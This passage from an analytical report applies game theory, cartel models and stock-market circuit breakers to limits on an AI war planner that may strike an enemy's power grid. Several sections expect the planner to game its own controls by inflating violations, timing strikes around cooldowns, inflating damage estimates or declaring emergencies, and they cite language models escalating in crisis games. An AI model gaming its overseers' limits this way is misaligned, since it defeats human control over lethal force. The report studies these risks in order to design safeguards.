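The first term guards against a single strike. A responds to it with probability 1 − *q*, so by the earlier test for deterrence, B gains nothing from the strike as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2.

The second term guards against an enemy who strikes every night. B then gets 5 whenever A forgives and 1 whenever A strikes back, an average of 1 + 4*q*. If A forgives one violation in three, B averages 2.33 a night, compared with 3 for holding back. If A forgives half of them, B averages 3 either way, and if A forgives more than half, B does better by striking every night.

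Under leniency, isolated accidents draw no response, and with a 1 percent error rate, any given pair of nights has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing two accidents by the same side. But leniency has a different weakness, because B can strike every other night and never draw a response. The table shows what B would average per night by doing this in a long war without errors, compared with 3 if it held back.

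| A's rule | B strikes every other night | B strikes every night |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 1 |
| Generous, forgiving one in three | 3 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4 | 1 |

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, confirmed the problem by simulation. In every version of their game, alternating between striking and sparing did better against tit-for-two-tats than playing tit-for-two-tats did.

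The limit of one third assumes that another night of war always follows. If another night follows with probability *w*, the first term becomes 1 − 2/(3*w*). A can forgive about 26 percent of violations if *w* is 0.9, 17 percent if it is 0.8, and none if it is 2/3.

A also has to count the violations it fails to answer for other reasons. With *w* at 0.9, the two-detector rule catches 81 percent of strikes and deterrence requires a response to 74 percent, which leaves room to forgive about one established violation in 12. But missed strikes already have some of the same effect as forgiveness. A side that misses 19 percent of strikes has a *q* of 0.19, and two such sides would keep restraint at 95 percent with a 1 percent error rate. A government with a demanding evidence threshold may therefore need little deliberate generosity, and also forgiving a third of established violations would invite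 attacks.

### Contrition and knowledge of one's own errors

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) describe contrite tit-for-tat in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* by giving each player a good or bad standing. A player that strikes without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by holding back. A player in good standing keeps it when it strikes an opponent in bad standing, and contrite tit-for-tat strikes only in that situation.

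If both sides in the earlier example follow the rule, A loses its standing on night 2 because of its stray missile. On night 3 B strikes back, which the rule allows, so A does not treat the strike as a violation. A holds back that night and regains its standing, and on night 4 both sides hold back.

Now suppose an electrical transformer in B catches fire on night 2 and B's planner records it as an attack. B strikes on night 3, believing the strike is justified. A knows of no error of its own, so it treats the strike as unprovoked and retaliates on night 4. The two sides then alternate strikes, as plain tit-for-tat players would. Contrition repairs errors of execution but not errors of perception, because neither side knows that a misperception has occurred.

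A contrite government therefore needs prompt and honest information about where its weapons land. It may learn within hours that a missile went astray, but it may never learn that a cyber tool spread to B's grid or that a militia used a shell the government had supplied. It also has to believe what it learns. In 1942 the British War Office denied that its commandos had tied any prisoners, and a government that believes such a denial will see the enemy's response as unprovoked cruelty.

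The planner is poorly suited to keep this record because it benefits from being released from its limits. A should give the separate detector staff the impact data for its own weapons and have them check it for a recent error before they report a violation.

The release condition needs an explicit exception as well, since B's response is a deliberate attack on the grid and would otherwise lift the limit. A could specify that an attack by B does not lift the limit if B is responding to an error by A and does no more damage than the error did. A would not be conceding that B's strike was lawful, and could still protest and demand compensation if B hit a substation that served only homes.

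Contrition's advantage over the other two rules is that B cannot trigger it. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, built this into a deterministic rule. A player normally follows tit-for-tat. After recognizing its own error, it does the opposite of the opponent's last move until mutual restraint returns or the opponent strikes twice in a row while the player holds back. The player can announce the rule in advance without risk, because only its own mistake activates the correction.

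The details of the rule don't suit a war. After a stray missile, A must do the opposite of what B did, and since B held back, A would have to follow its accident with a deliberate attack. If B uses the same rule, both return to restraint within three more nights. If B never strikes back, A keeps striking indefinitely. Yi and colleagues wanted this, because it stops unconditionally peaceful players from spreading through a population and attracting exploiters. A government could borrow the idea that its own error triggers the correction, but use the simpler contrite response.

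### Tournaments with noise

A computer tournament published in 1991 added noise to Axelrod's design. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the effective programs tended to be generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity with contrition, using tournaments, simulated evolution and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly without risking exploitation. A's best choice therefore depends on how B's planner handles errors, which A may not know. The study's errors were errors in carrying out a choice, the kind that contrition can repair.

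*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025) complicates the case for generosity. Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the original code of all 63 entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 percent, so Axelrod might have announced another winner with different random numbers.

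When Knight and colleagues added errors to 1 percent of moves, the ranking changed substantially. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, slightly less than the average entry. That is hard to reconcile with the 1991 tournament, but the entrants who wrote these 63 programs had not been told to expect errors, and generous tit-for-tat was not among the programs. In a larger tournament without noise, generous tit-for-tat forgave one defection in three and came third, with 2.819 points a round to tit-for-tat's 2.812.

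Borufsen's program is a useful model for A because it combines forgiveness with suspicion. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating strikes and mutual striking. Every 25 turns it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and stops cooperating if the opponent seems random or very hostile.

How a government measures success also matters. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the design of the tournament, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. In a tournament described in Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments*, generous tit-for-tat came second on average score but 18th on the number of opponents it beat. A government that cares mainly about its own electricity supply can accept that result, but one that judges itself by whether B is worse off will see generosity as losing.

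### Experiments with people

Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 volunteers at Harvard play the repeated game for money. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed the other player's.

The researchers measured how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, and called this leniency. They used "forgiveness" more narrowly than this report does, for a return to cooperation after punishing the partner. The table shows the version in which cooperation was most valuable.

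| Error rate | Kept cooperating after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing | Cooperation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

People became much more patient when they knew that a defection might be an accident. With an error rate of 1 in 16, they cooperated as much as people who faced no errors. Many wrote afterward that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. Patience also depended on the payoff from cooperation. When it was so low that constant defection was the only equilibrium, players cooperated in 32 percent of moves, compared with 49 to 61 percent in the other versions with the same error rate.

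FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful. Success meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction, so the result supports the experiment's main finding more than its exact percentages.

The experiment provides less evidence about contrition. Players knew about their own errors, so they had the information they needed to be contrite, but none of the 20 strategies that the researchers tried to detect was contrite.

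Another experiment suggests that generosity can change an opponent's behavior over time. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played against fixed computer programs that were either extortionate, designed to take the larger share of any gains, or generous, designed to accept the smaller share. People cooperated 67.7 percent of the time with the generous programs and 34.2 percent with the extortionate ones. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. The generous programs also scored more than 18 percent higher than the extortionate ones.

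These participants all played for modest sums. In the Harvard experiment, they took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision and earned about $22. Their patience shows that people are readily lenient when errors are common and have minor consequences, but a minister whose city has lost power faces different pressures.

### An enemy who learns the rule

If B knows that A forgives exactly one violation in three, a single strike leaves B no worse off on average in a long war. A should therefore forgive somewhat less often than that. If A forgives 30 percent of violations, for example, B's expected loss from a strike is 2.1 points, against a gain of 2.

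Knowing how often A forgives helps B much less than knowing which violation A will forgive. If A always overlooks the first attack of the month, B can attack once a month without a response. The random draw that decides whether A forgives should therefore take place after the detector's staff have reported, and neither B nor A's own planner should be able to predict it. A planner that knew the next violation would bring a response would have more reason to provoke that violation.

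A random draw is awkward for a government to defend, particularly if people died in the attack. Yi and colleagues note that random factors are unpopular in public policy. Officials could instead forgive attacks under conditions such as bad weather or a recent change of commander in B, but B could wait for those conditions before attacking. They could also avoid the draw by answering every violation at two-thirds strength. If harm and benefit grow in proportion to the size of a strike, this deters B about as well as answering two violations in three at full strength.

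Attacks disguised as accidents are a larger problem than a known forgiveness rate. Under generous tit-for-tat, B gains nothing from a disguise because A's response doesn't depend on why B struck. But A's release condition requires a deliberate attack. If B can pass off 20 percent of its strikes as accidents and A forgives a third of the rest, A answers only 53 percent of all strikes, well below the two-thirds it needs even in a long war. To stay at two-thirds, A could forgive no more than one established violation in six. Some players in the Harvard experiment described a similar trick of cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partners would blame the errors, but the researchers did not find significant numbers of players doing this in their estimates.

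Contrite tit-for-tat resists this trick because it punishes accidents too, and the side that made the error is supposed to accept the punishment. But a strike on B's grid in response to a known accident would be a false release under A's rule, and A could not justify it as a reprisal if the law protected the target. A can safely adopt the contrite part of the strategy for its own errors, but it cannot demand the same of B by bombing B for an accident.

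Forgiveness needs a limit when the enemy keeps exploiting it, as happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. If B strikes every night and A forgives a third of the attacks, A averages 0.67 points a night, whereas it would get 1 by always striking back. A could suspend forgiveness when B's violations over a month clearly exceed the accident rate. Borufsen's program makes a similar check every 25 turns.

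### Applying the results to a war

Molander's formula uses the payoffs of the side that might attack, so A must use B's payoffs. Suppose B gains 2 points from a strike and has installed backup generators, which reduce its loss from A's response. If the loss falls from 3 points to 2.5, A can forgive one violation in five instead of one in three. If it falls to 2, A can forgive none. A will rarely know these values precisely, and B has an incentive to understate how much a blackout would hurt it.

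The formula also leaves out how much an attack hurts A. It shows when B stops gaining from strikes, but A may have lost more than it can bear well before then. One attack on a control center could decide a campaign before A could respond. A should forgive only attacks whose damage it can repair and could withstand again, such as the loss of one substation with no deaths.

*Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, a 2020 student paper by Gevers, simulated players who moved around a grid, gained or lost energy in each game, and died when it ran out. With errors in up to 10 percent of moves, harsher conditions favored more generous players, while contrite players did best when uncertainty was high. The survival of both rules is encouraging, but the players usually died after a run of losses and were replaced by new ones, whereas a state that loses a war to one surprise attack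 has no offspring to carry on its strategy.

The best forgiveness rate also depends on which opponents a player meets. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated an earlier simulation of 121 strategies competing over 12,000 generations. Constant defectors led at first, but by the 250th generation a strategy close to tit-for-tat had displaced them. Increasingly generous strategies then replaced it, up to a forgiveness rate of 30 percent. When players met only their neighbors, a rate of two-thirds did best. Against a single determined enemy, that rate would be disastrous, since B could strike every night and earn 3.67 points. The order of events in the first simulation is more relevant to A, since generosity prospered only after strict reciprocity had removed the exploiters.

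Whether the two sides strike at once or in turn matters less for generosity than for some other rules. The share *q*/(*q* + *e*) is the same either way. Neill describes Firm But Fair, a rule under which a player strikes only if the enemy struck while that player was holding back. Two such players recover from an error when they take turns, but retaliate endlessly when they move together. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a forgiving strategy dominated the one cooperative outcome of the turn-taking game with noise. Two hostile outcomes were also stable, one in which everybody always defected and one in which a single defection ended cooperation for good. A's forgiveness cannot restore the limit if B's planner behaves in either of those ways.

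Morrow found very few instances of such restraint, so there is little history to check any of this against. When Britain and Canada unshackled their prisoners first in 1942, Germany's refusal to follow did them little harm, because they had given up only an illegal reprisal. A would take a greater risk by leaving an attack on its grid unanswered in the last weeks of a war, when B has little to lose if A stops showing restraint.

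## Cooldowns and automatic expiry

A government that decides to answer a violation can still control when the response may start, when it must end, and how soon another may follow. Each needs its own timing rule.

A delay before any release guards against haste. A's planner might have to wait 48 hours after the detector's staff report a violation, even if ministers are ready to approve a response at once. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, warns that autonomous weapons are designed to cut the time between detection and attack from minutes to seconds. Two days would give analysts time to examine debris and B time to explain.

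A minimum gap between releases slows a runaway exchange. In the earlier example with a response factor of 1.2, each response took two hours to plan, so 12 fit in a day, and the last did about 89 units of harm. If A may start only one release a day, A responds, B answers, and A has to wait. That day has only two responses, and the second does about 14 units of harm. The gap doesn't change the response factor, so the exchange will still grow, but more slowly, unless someone uses the time to stop it.

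An expiry date helps prevent a response from continuing after its cause has ended. The four-part rule restores A's limit once B has stopped, but someone has to establish that B has stopped. Germany's shackling order of 1942 remained in force for most of a year after Britain and Canada had unshackled their prisoners. With an expiry date, the limit would return after, say, seven days unless officials renewed the release on evidence of new violations.

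A also has to decide what to do with its response if B stays quiet during the delay. In a tit-for-tat cascade, each side answers only the other's last strike, so the cascade ends if A skips one response. If A postpones it, the late strike restarts the exchange. But if A always dropped its response after a quiet delay, B could strike, wait, and strike again without ever facing a response. A could instead drop the response only if the evidence has weakened during the delay.

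The delay should start when the detector's staff report a finding, not when the planner reports a suspicion. Otherwise, the planner could report every transformer fire and always have one delay about to run out. One minimum gap should cover the whole grid, because separate gaps for substations and transmission lines would let the planner alternate between them.

### How long a punishment has to last

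Economists who study price-fixing have examined punishments of fixed length. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. The price may fall because a rival has produced too much or because demand has dropped. If it falls below a trigger level, all the firms compete at full strength for a set number of periods and then return to cooperation.

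Nilssen's *Dynamic oligopoly theory* teaches a simpler version in which two firms share a market where demand sometimes vanishes for one period. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether customers stayed away or its rival undercut it. Whenever this happens, both firms cut their prices to cost and earn nothing for a set number of periods. A cheater gains its rival's half of one period's profit, so the punishment must cost it at least that much. A longer punishment wastes profit, so the best length is the shortest that deters cheating. If each period's profit is worth three-quarters of the previous period's and demand vanishes a quarter of the time, that length is four periods. If the figures are nine-tenths and one-fifth, it is two.

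In this equilibrium, neither firm cheats, and every price war follows a drop in demand. Ellison explains in *Dynamic Competition* that the firms must still fight these wars, because if one firm kept its price high however long it went without customers, the other would undercut it.

The same reasoning applies to the grid. Suppose that after a bad signal, such as an unexplained explosion, both sides strike for *n* nights and then stop. Let *a* be the chance of a bad signal on a night when both hold back, and *h* the chance on a night when B strikes. By striking, B gains 2 points and raises the chance of punishment from *a* to *h*. Each night of punishment costs B about 2 points, or slightly less, because false alarms would have spoiled some of those nights anyway. If *w* is the probability of another night, B gains nothing from striking when

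(*w* + *w*² + … + *w*^*n*)(*h* − 2*a*) ≥ 1

The table assumes a long war, with *w* at 0.99 and *h* at 90 percent. If both sides showed full restraint and made no errors, each would score 3 points a night.

| Chance of a false alarm per night | Shortest sufficient punishment | Average payoff at that length | Average payoff with 10 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 nights | 2.96 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2 nights | 2.67 | 2.00 |
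| 20% | 3 nights | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 4 nights | 1.91 | 1.50 |

Extending the punishment from two nights to ten lowers each side's score by 0.14 points a night when false alarms are rare, and by 0.67 points when they happen on one night in ten. At a false alarm rate of 45 percent, no punishment is long enough.

A cannot adopt the model's trigger, because a bad signal does not establish a deliberate attack. Every punishment in the model would be a false release under A's rule, and it would also be illegal if the law protected the target. The model's reasoning about length still applies, because some of A's findings will be wrong and a short response limits the harm from each error.

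Software can also learn to end its punishments. Ellison describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs usually learned, by trial and error, to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. But both programs gained from high prices, while a planner rewarded only for battlefield success has no such shared interest with its enemy.

### The Flash Crash and the halts that followed

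The best-known pauses for automated systems are circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices. US exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but they did not stop the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by exchanges with advice from trading firms, the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a penny. The first trigger was a fall of 10 percent, and it applied only until 2:30.

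During those 13 minutes, an automated program sold about 35,000 stock-index futures contracts worth $1.9 billion, according to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*. Buy orders had almost run out when a separate safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

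In June 2010, regulators approved five-minute halts in certain individual stocks after a price swing of 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Two years later, the exchanges lowered the market-wide triggers. A fall of 7 or 13 percent now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends the trading day.

Writers on military AI soon took up the idea. Defense One (2015) described a person in the decision process as a "human circuit breaker". The fullest proposal, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, calls for a treaty under which states would measure escalation by factors such as growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, a breaker in every autonomous weapon and AI decision system would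 pause or scale back offensive action but let reconnaissance continue.

According to the proposal, high-frequency trading algorithms were the primary drivers of the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. If programs behaving as usual can contribute to a crash, testing each planner alone may not reveal how two will interact.

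### Do halts calm markets?

Much of the evidence comes from March 2020, when the pandemic led to four 15-minute halts in stock trading in ten days. The MWCB Working Group found that volatility quickly subsided after trading resumed and that the halts apparently did no harm, but it could not observe what would have happened without them. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to estimate this by comparing changes across groups. It found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening but also increased purchases of the worst-hit stocks, and it concluded that they were stabilizing overall.

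Studies disagree more about the period before a halt. Traders who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell first. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) cites a theory by Subrahmanyam that this rush can worsen the price movements a halt is meant to contain. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues call this the magnet effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model predicts that volatility and trading will rise as the market nears the trigger, and US futures data from 2013 to 2020 were broadly consistent with this. But the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts. The MWCB Working Group also saw no magnet effect, noting that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent trigger. That single day is weak evidence against a pattern found across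 seven years of data.

Triggers set too close to ordinary price swings have the worst record. China introduced a 5 percent trigger in January 2016, and the market hit it on two of the first four days. Regulators quickly abolished it (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). In October 1997, the US market reopened after a 30-minute halt, fell to the next trigger within 24 minutes and closed for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a belief that low, closely spaced triggers may have added to the selling. Tying the halt to volatility instead of a fixed price might help, since it weakens the magnet effect in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

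The initial delay creates little risk that A's own planner will rush in this way, because the strikes are still forbidden. An expiry date creates more risk, because a planner that will lose its permission on Sunday may hurry through strikes on Saturday, much as some language models escalated near a deadline in crisis games. A could require the planner to submit every proposed strike when the release begins, so that it can't propose new ones on the last day. The treaty's escalation measure would give both sides a reason to rush, since each would want to finish its attacks before the breaker stopped them.

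### Stopping one side only

A stock exchange can stop buyers and sellers together, but A's government can stop only A's planner. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that combat has no central control, so its proposal depends on a treaty. B could sign the treaty and then disable its own circuit breaker.

Even cooperating exchanges did not all stop trading at the same time during the March 2020 halts. The CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading manually after a conference call, about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during the delay. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts, but A could not cancel missiles that had already landed.

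Traders also rely on a public index that updates every second, while A and B would each calculate the level of escalation from their own intelligence. B could hide the forces it was moving to a new front. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Such a forum could help two enemies negotiate matching pauses, though it could not enforce them.

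A's own cooldown is most useful when the exchange began with an error. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) offers a loose parallel from a simulated stock market. Trading halts and price limits generally worked equally well under matching settings. Halts did better under some other settings, but according to the study, this advantage applies only when erroneous orders cause the fall and the rule covers individual stocks.

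### Attacks timed to a pause

If a breaker stopped all of A's offensive operations for 72 hours, B could seize a bridge on the first day and fortify it before A could counterattack. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that its breaker could favor an aggressor who avoids setting it off. It proposes measuring subtler forms of aggression and letting defenders respond proportionally, and argues that some short-term defeats are worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. It cites no tests of these replies but suggests that the Pentagon's AI office simulate them.

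B could also trigger the breaker on purpose. If opening a new front raises the escalation measure, B could open a minor one to halt an offensive that A is about to win.

A narrower cooldown avoids most of these problems. A should have to wait only before lifting its limit on attacking B's grid, and should be free to defend itself throughout. Air defenses can keep firing, repair crews can keep working, and troops can counterattack at the bridge, because the limit never protected B's soldiers there. The hard case is a seizure that A can stop only by cutting power to the railway carrying B's reinforcements. If the law permits that strike, ministers could declare an emergency and end the delay early. The planner should not be able to declare one, since it would gain from doing so.

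The delay must also be short enough to preserve deterrence. In the earlier example with *w* at 0.9, a response that was certain to come on the third night still deterred a single strike, but one on the fourth night did not. A should therefore run the delay alongside the inquiry and the wait for approval, instead of adding it afterward.

Expiry alone gives B no safe moment to attack. In Green and Porter's model, a bad signal in the first period after a punishment starts another punishment. B gets an opening when A also sets a long minimum gap between releases. If a release lasts three days and A may start one only every ten days, B can attack on the fourth day, knowing that A cannot respond for a week. With *w* at 0.9, B gains 2 points and expects to lose only 1.43.

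A could shorten the gap, or count every confirmed violation during it toward the next response. It could also waive the delay if B strikes within a month of an expiry, but an accident in that month would then bring a false release sooner. Keeping the expiry date secret would make it harder for B to time an attack, but B would also be unsure when A's strikes would end, and so when it could safely hold back.

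B might also use a pause to rearm. It could move air defenses to its substations, disperse spare transformers or install generators, all of which would make A's eventual response hurt less. A can use the same days to repair its own grid and restock, so the pause favors whichever side uses it better, perhaps one that is losing or waiting for a shipment. A should continue reconnaissance and may attack ammunition depots and military convoys that the limit never covered. But rearming is not a violation and should not end the delay early. Otherwise, the planner could treat any convoy of trucks as a reason to start striking substations.

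## Limiting what a release permits

A release that begins and ends on schedule can still do great damage if it permits too much. The one-line order about the power grid is the extreme case, because a single violation removes the whole limit.

A serious argument for such an order is that it can deter an attack when tit-for-tat would not. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A player spares the enemy until the enemy strikes, then strikes in every later round. With the payoffs used earlier, this threat deters an attack if the probability of another round is at least 1/2, while tit-for-tat needs at least 2/3.

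But a grim trigger never recovers from a mistake. If errors affect 1 percent of moves, two such players have an even chance of getting through 34 nights without one, and after the first error they strike each other for the rest of the war. Tit-for-tat players with the same error rate would still hold back about 75 percent of the time on night 34.

A full release also leaves A with nothing more to threaten. B loses nothing extra by hitting a second substation, because A is already free to destroy every substation in B. If A may destroy only one substation in return, B still has the rest of its grid to protect. A full release also gives the planner the strongest incentive to find a violation, since a single fire of doubtful cause could open every target.

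Morrow's IILJ draft draws a comparison with ice hockey. Professional players in North America fight often, but under unwritten codes that require both players to signal consent and the fight to end when one of them falls. In international hockey, fights are rare but unrestrained. A 1987 junior championship game between Canada and the Soviet Union ended in a brawl among all the players, and officials had to turn off the arena lights to stop it. A's order likewise has to state how its forces may respond, as well as when.

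### The power-grid rule with scope caps

A scope cap limits the kind, amount, place or duration of what a release permits. With a full set of caps, the rule for A's planner might read as follows.

1. Forbidden act: the planner may not propose or order an attack on B's power stations, substations or transmission lines.
2. Release condition: A's officials have found that B deliberately attacked one of these in A.
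3. Permitted response: A may attack the same kind of installation that B attacked, in the facing region of B. A may make no more strikes than B made, and their total expected harm may not exceed 80 percent of A's estimate of the harm it suffered.
4. Floor: whatever B does, A may not attack reactors, dams or waterworks, cut the power to a hospital, or mine the roads that repair crews use.
5. Return to restraint: the limit binds again when A has used its allowance, when B has stopped, or after seven days, whichever comes first. Any unused allowance lapses.

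If B wrecks one substation and A estimates the harm at 10 units, A may make one strike with an expected harm of up to 8. Both the cap on number and the cap on amount are needed, because without the first the planner could divide its 8 units among 16 small attacks, which B's planner might record as 16 violations, and without the second one strike could black out a city. The regional cap matters because a strike near B's capital might look like the start of an attack on the government.

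The law may forbid A from matching B's attack exactly. If B hits a substation that serves only homes, A may have to respond by hitting a substation that is a lawful military target, protected only by policy.

The floor has to cover effects as well as named sites, because a substation that A is permitted to attack may also power a hospital. B can exploit this protection by connecting a radar to the hospital's supply, much as Iraq parked jets beside archaeological sites during the 1991 Gulf War. A's best response is usually to attack the radar itself, which the floor does not protect.

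### Setting the amount when estimates are wrong

The figure of 80 percent comes from the error in A's damage estimates. Let *H* be the true harm and *u* the largest proportion by which A's estimate may exceed it. The estimate can then be as high as (1 + *u*)*H*. If A caps its response at a share *c* of the estimate, the response never exceeds the true harm as long as

*c* ≤ 1/(1 + *u*)

If estimates run up to 25 percent high, *c* is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. The table shows the cap's effect when A estimates 10 units and therefore responds with 8.

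| A's estimate of 10 is | True harm | Response as a share of true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% too high | 8 | 100% |
| Correct | 10 | 80% |
| 25% too low | 13.3 | 60% |

This assumes that A's own strikes do exactly the harm A expects. If they may do up to 25 percent more, the cap has to fall to 1/(1.25 × 1.25), or 64 percent.

Each reduction weakens the threat. At 80 percent strength, B's loss in the earlier example falls from 3 points to 2.4, which still deters a strike worth 2 points if the probability of another night is at least 83 percent. At 64 percent, the loss is 1.92, so B gains by striking however long the war lasts. Even the 80 percent cap fails to deter B if A's two-detector rule detects only 81 percent of strikes, because B's expected loss is then 1.94. A therefore gains more from better damage estimates than from a more cautious cap.

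No real estimate has a firm maximum error. A's staff could compare past first-day estimates with the final damage surveys and use, as the maximum, an error that only one estimate in 20 exceeded. The detector's staff, rather than the planner, should make the estimates, because a higher figure would give the planner a larger allowance.

The cap also restrains only A. If B always answers with 1.5 times the harm it suffers, the exchange shrinks only if A's responses stay below two-thirds of the harm A suffers. Responses that small no longer deter a single strike, even in a long war. Against such an enemy, A has to rely on the cap on the number of strikes and on its willingness to leave some of B's responses unanswered.

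### Responses in kind

A response in kind is easy to recognize because both sides can count wrecked substations. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) lists features that make a threshold strong, including agreed definitions, long precedent, overt actions, and first-order rather than cascading effects. A destroyed transformer is a first-order effect that a satellite can photograph. The water shortage that follows is a cascading effect, and B may never learn how bad it was. A can limit its response by the number of substations, to show B that the response matches, and also by the estimated harm. The lower limit should apply.

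Gas warfare in the First World War illustrates how long retaliation can stay limited to the enemy's own method. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915 the Germans released gas from cylinders and maintained that this did not break the ban. The British and French also began with cylinders, and the IILJ draft dates the first breach of the ban to February 1916, when France used gas shells. Matching the enemy's method may have helped preserve the ban for about ten months, but it did not stop the use of gas from spreading.

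### Responses in another domain

If A responds to the loss of a substation by closing one of B's ports, the two sides need an exchange rate between electricity and shipping. Suppose A's staff value both the lost substation and a one-day port closure at 10 units. B's staff value the closure at 15 and choose a response they also value at 15, but A's staff value that response at 22.5. Both staffs meant to match the harm, but each had a response factor of 1.5.

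The choice of domain may also send a message that the side choosing it did not intend. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, argue that land, sea, air, space and cyber operations differ in character, so the choice among them has political consequences. B may see a naval response to a land attack as a decision to widen the war.

Japan's response to air raids was extreme and fell in another category, the treatment of prisoners. A Japanese law of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato later testified that the law was meant to prevent further raids by frightening American mothers into starting an antiwar movement. According to the IILJ draft, officers under Sato beheaded 17 captured American airmen near Fukuoka on 15 August 1945, after they had heard the emperor announce the surrender and there were no more raids to deter.

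A survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, which they describe in Good Authority, also tested whether people treat equal damage alike when the weapons differ. They were looking for a firebreak, a boundary between kinds of weapons that people hesitate to cross, whatever the damage. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited online, each read about a cyber, air or nuclear attack on critical US infrastructure. The consequences of the attack also varied.

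When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear. If only the damage had mattered, the three figures would have been about the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find it less frightening than bombs. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study, notes that the reason is still unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism.

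The result gives A a reason to limit the means of a response as well as its target. If B shuts down a substation by hacking and A destroys one with a missile, many people may see A as the side that escalated, even if the blackouts last equally long. But it is hard to control how much damage a cyber response does. Kreps and Schneider warn that a tool built to do enormous damage may do almost nothing against the enemy's actual software.

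The firebreak is not very solid, either, since 42 percent of respondents still supported airstrikes in the cyber scenario. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favor answering cyberattacks in kind but will escalate as damage and casualties mount. Both experiments surveyed the public about hypothetical attacks, and commanders in the middle of a war may react differently. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations relieve pressure in relatively peaceful periods but can be destabilizing in an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has seen them used in a crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and finds no research that justifies confidence that they would not escalate one.

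Evidence on the nuclear boundary is weaker still. Kreps and Schneider wrote when Washington was discussing whether to threaten nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on water or energy facilities. They concluded that Americans would find such a response excessive, which would make the threat hard to believe. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* says that far too much writing on the subject rests on unfounded hypotheses. A should add nuclear weapons to the floor, so that no finding about the grid can lead the planner to propose them.

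### Keeping the rules on different subjects separate

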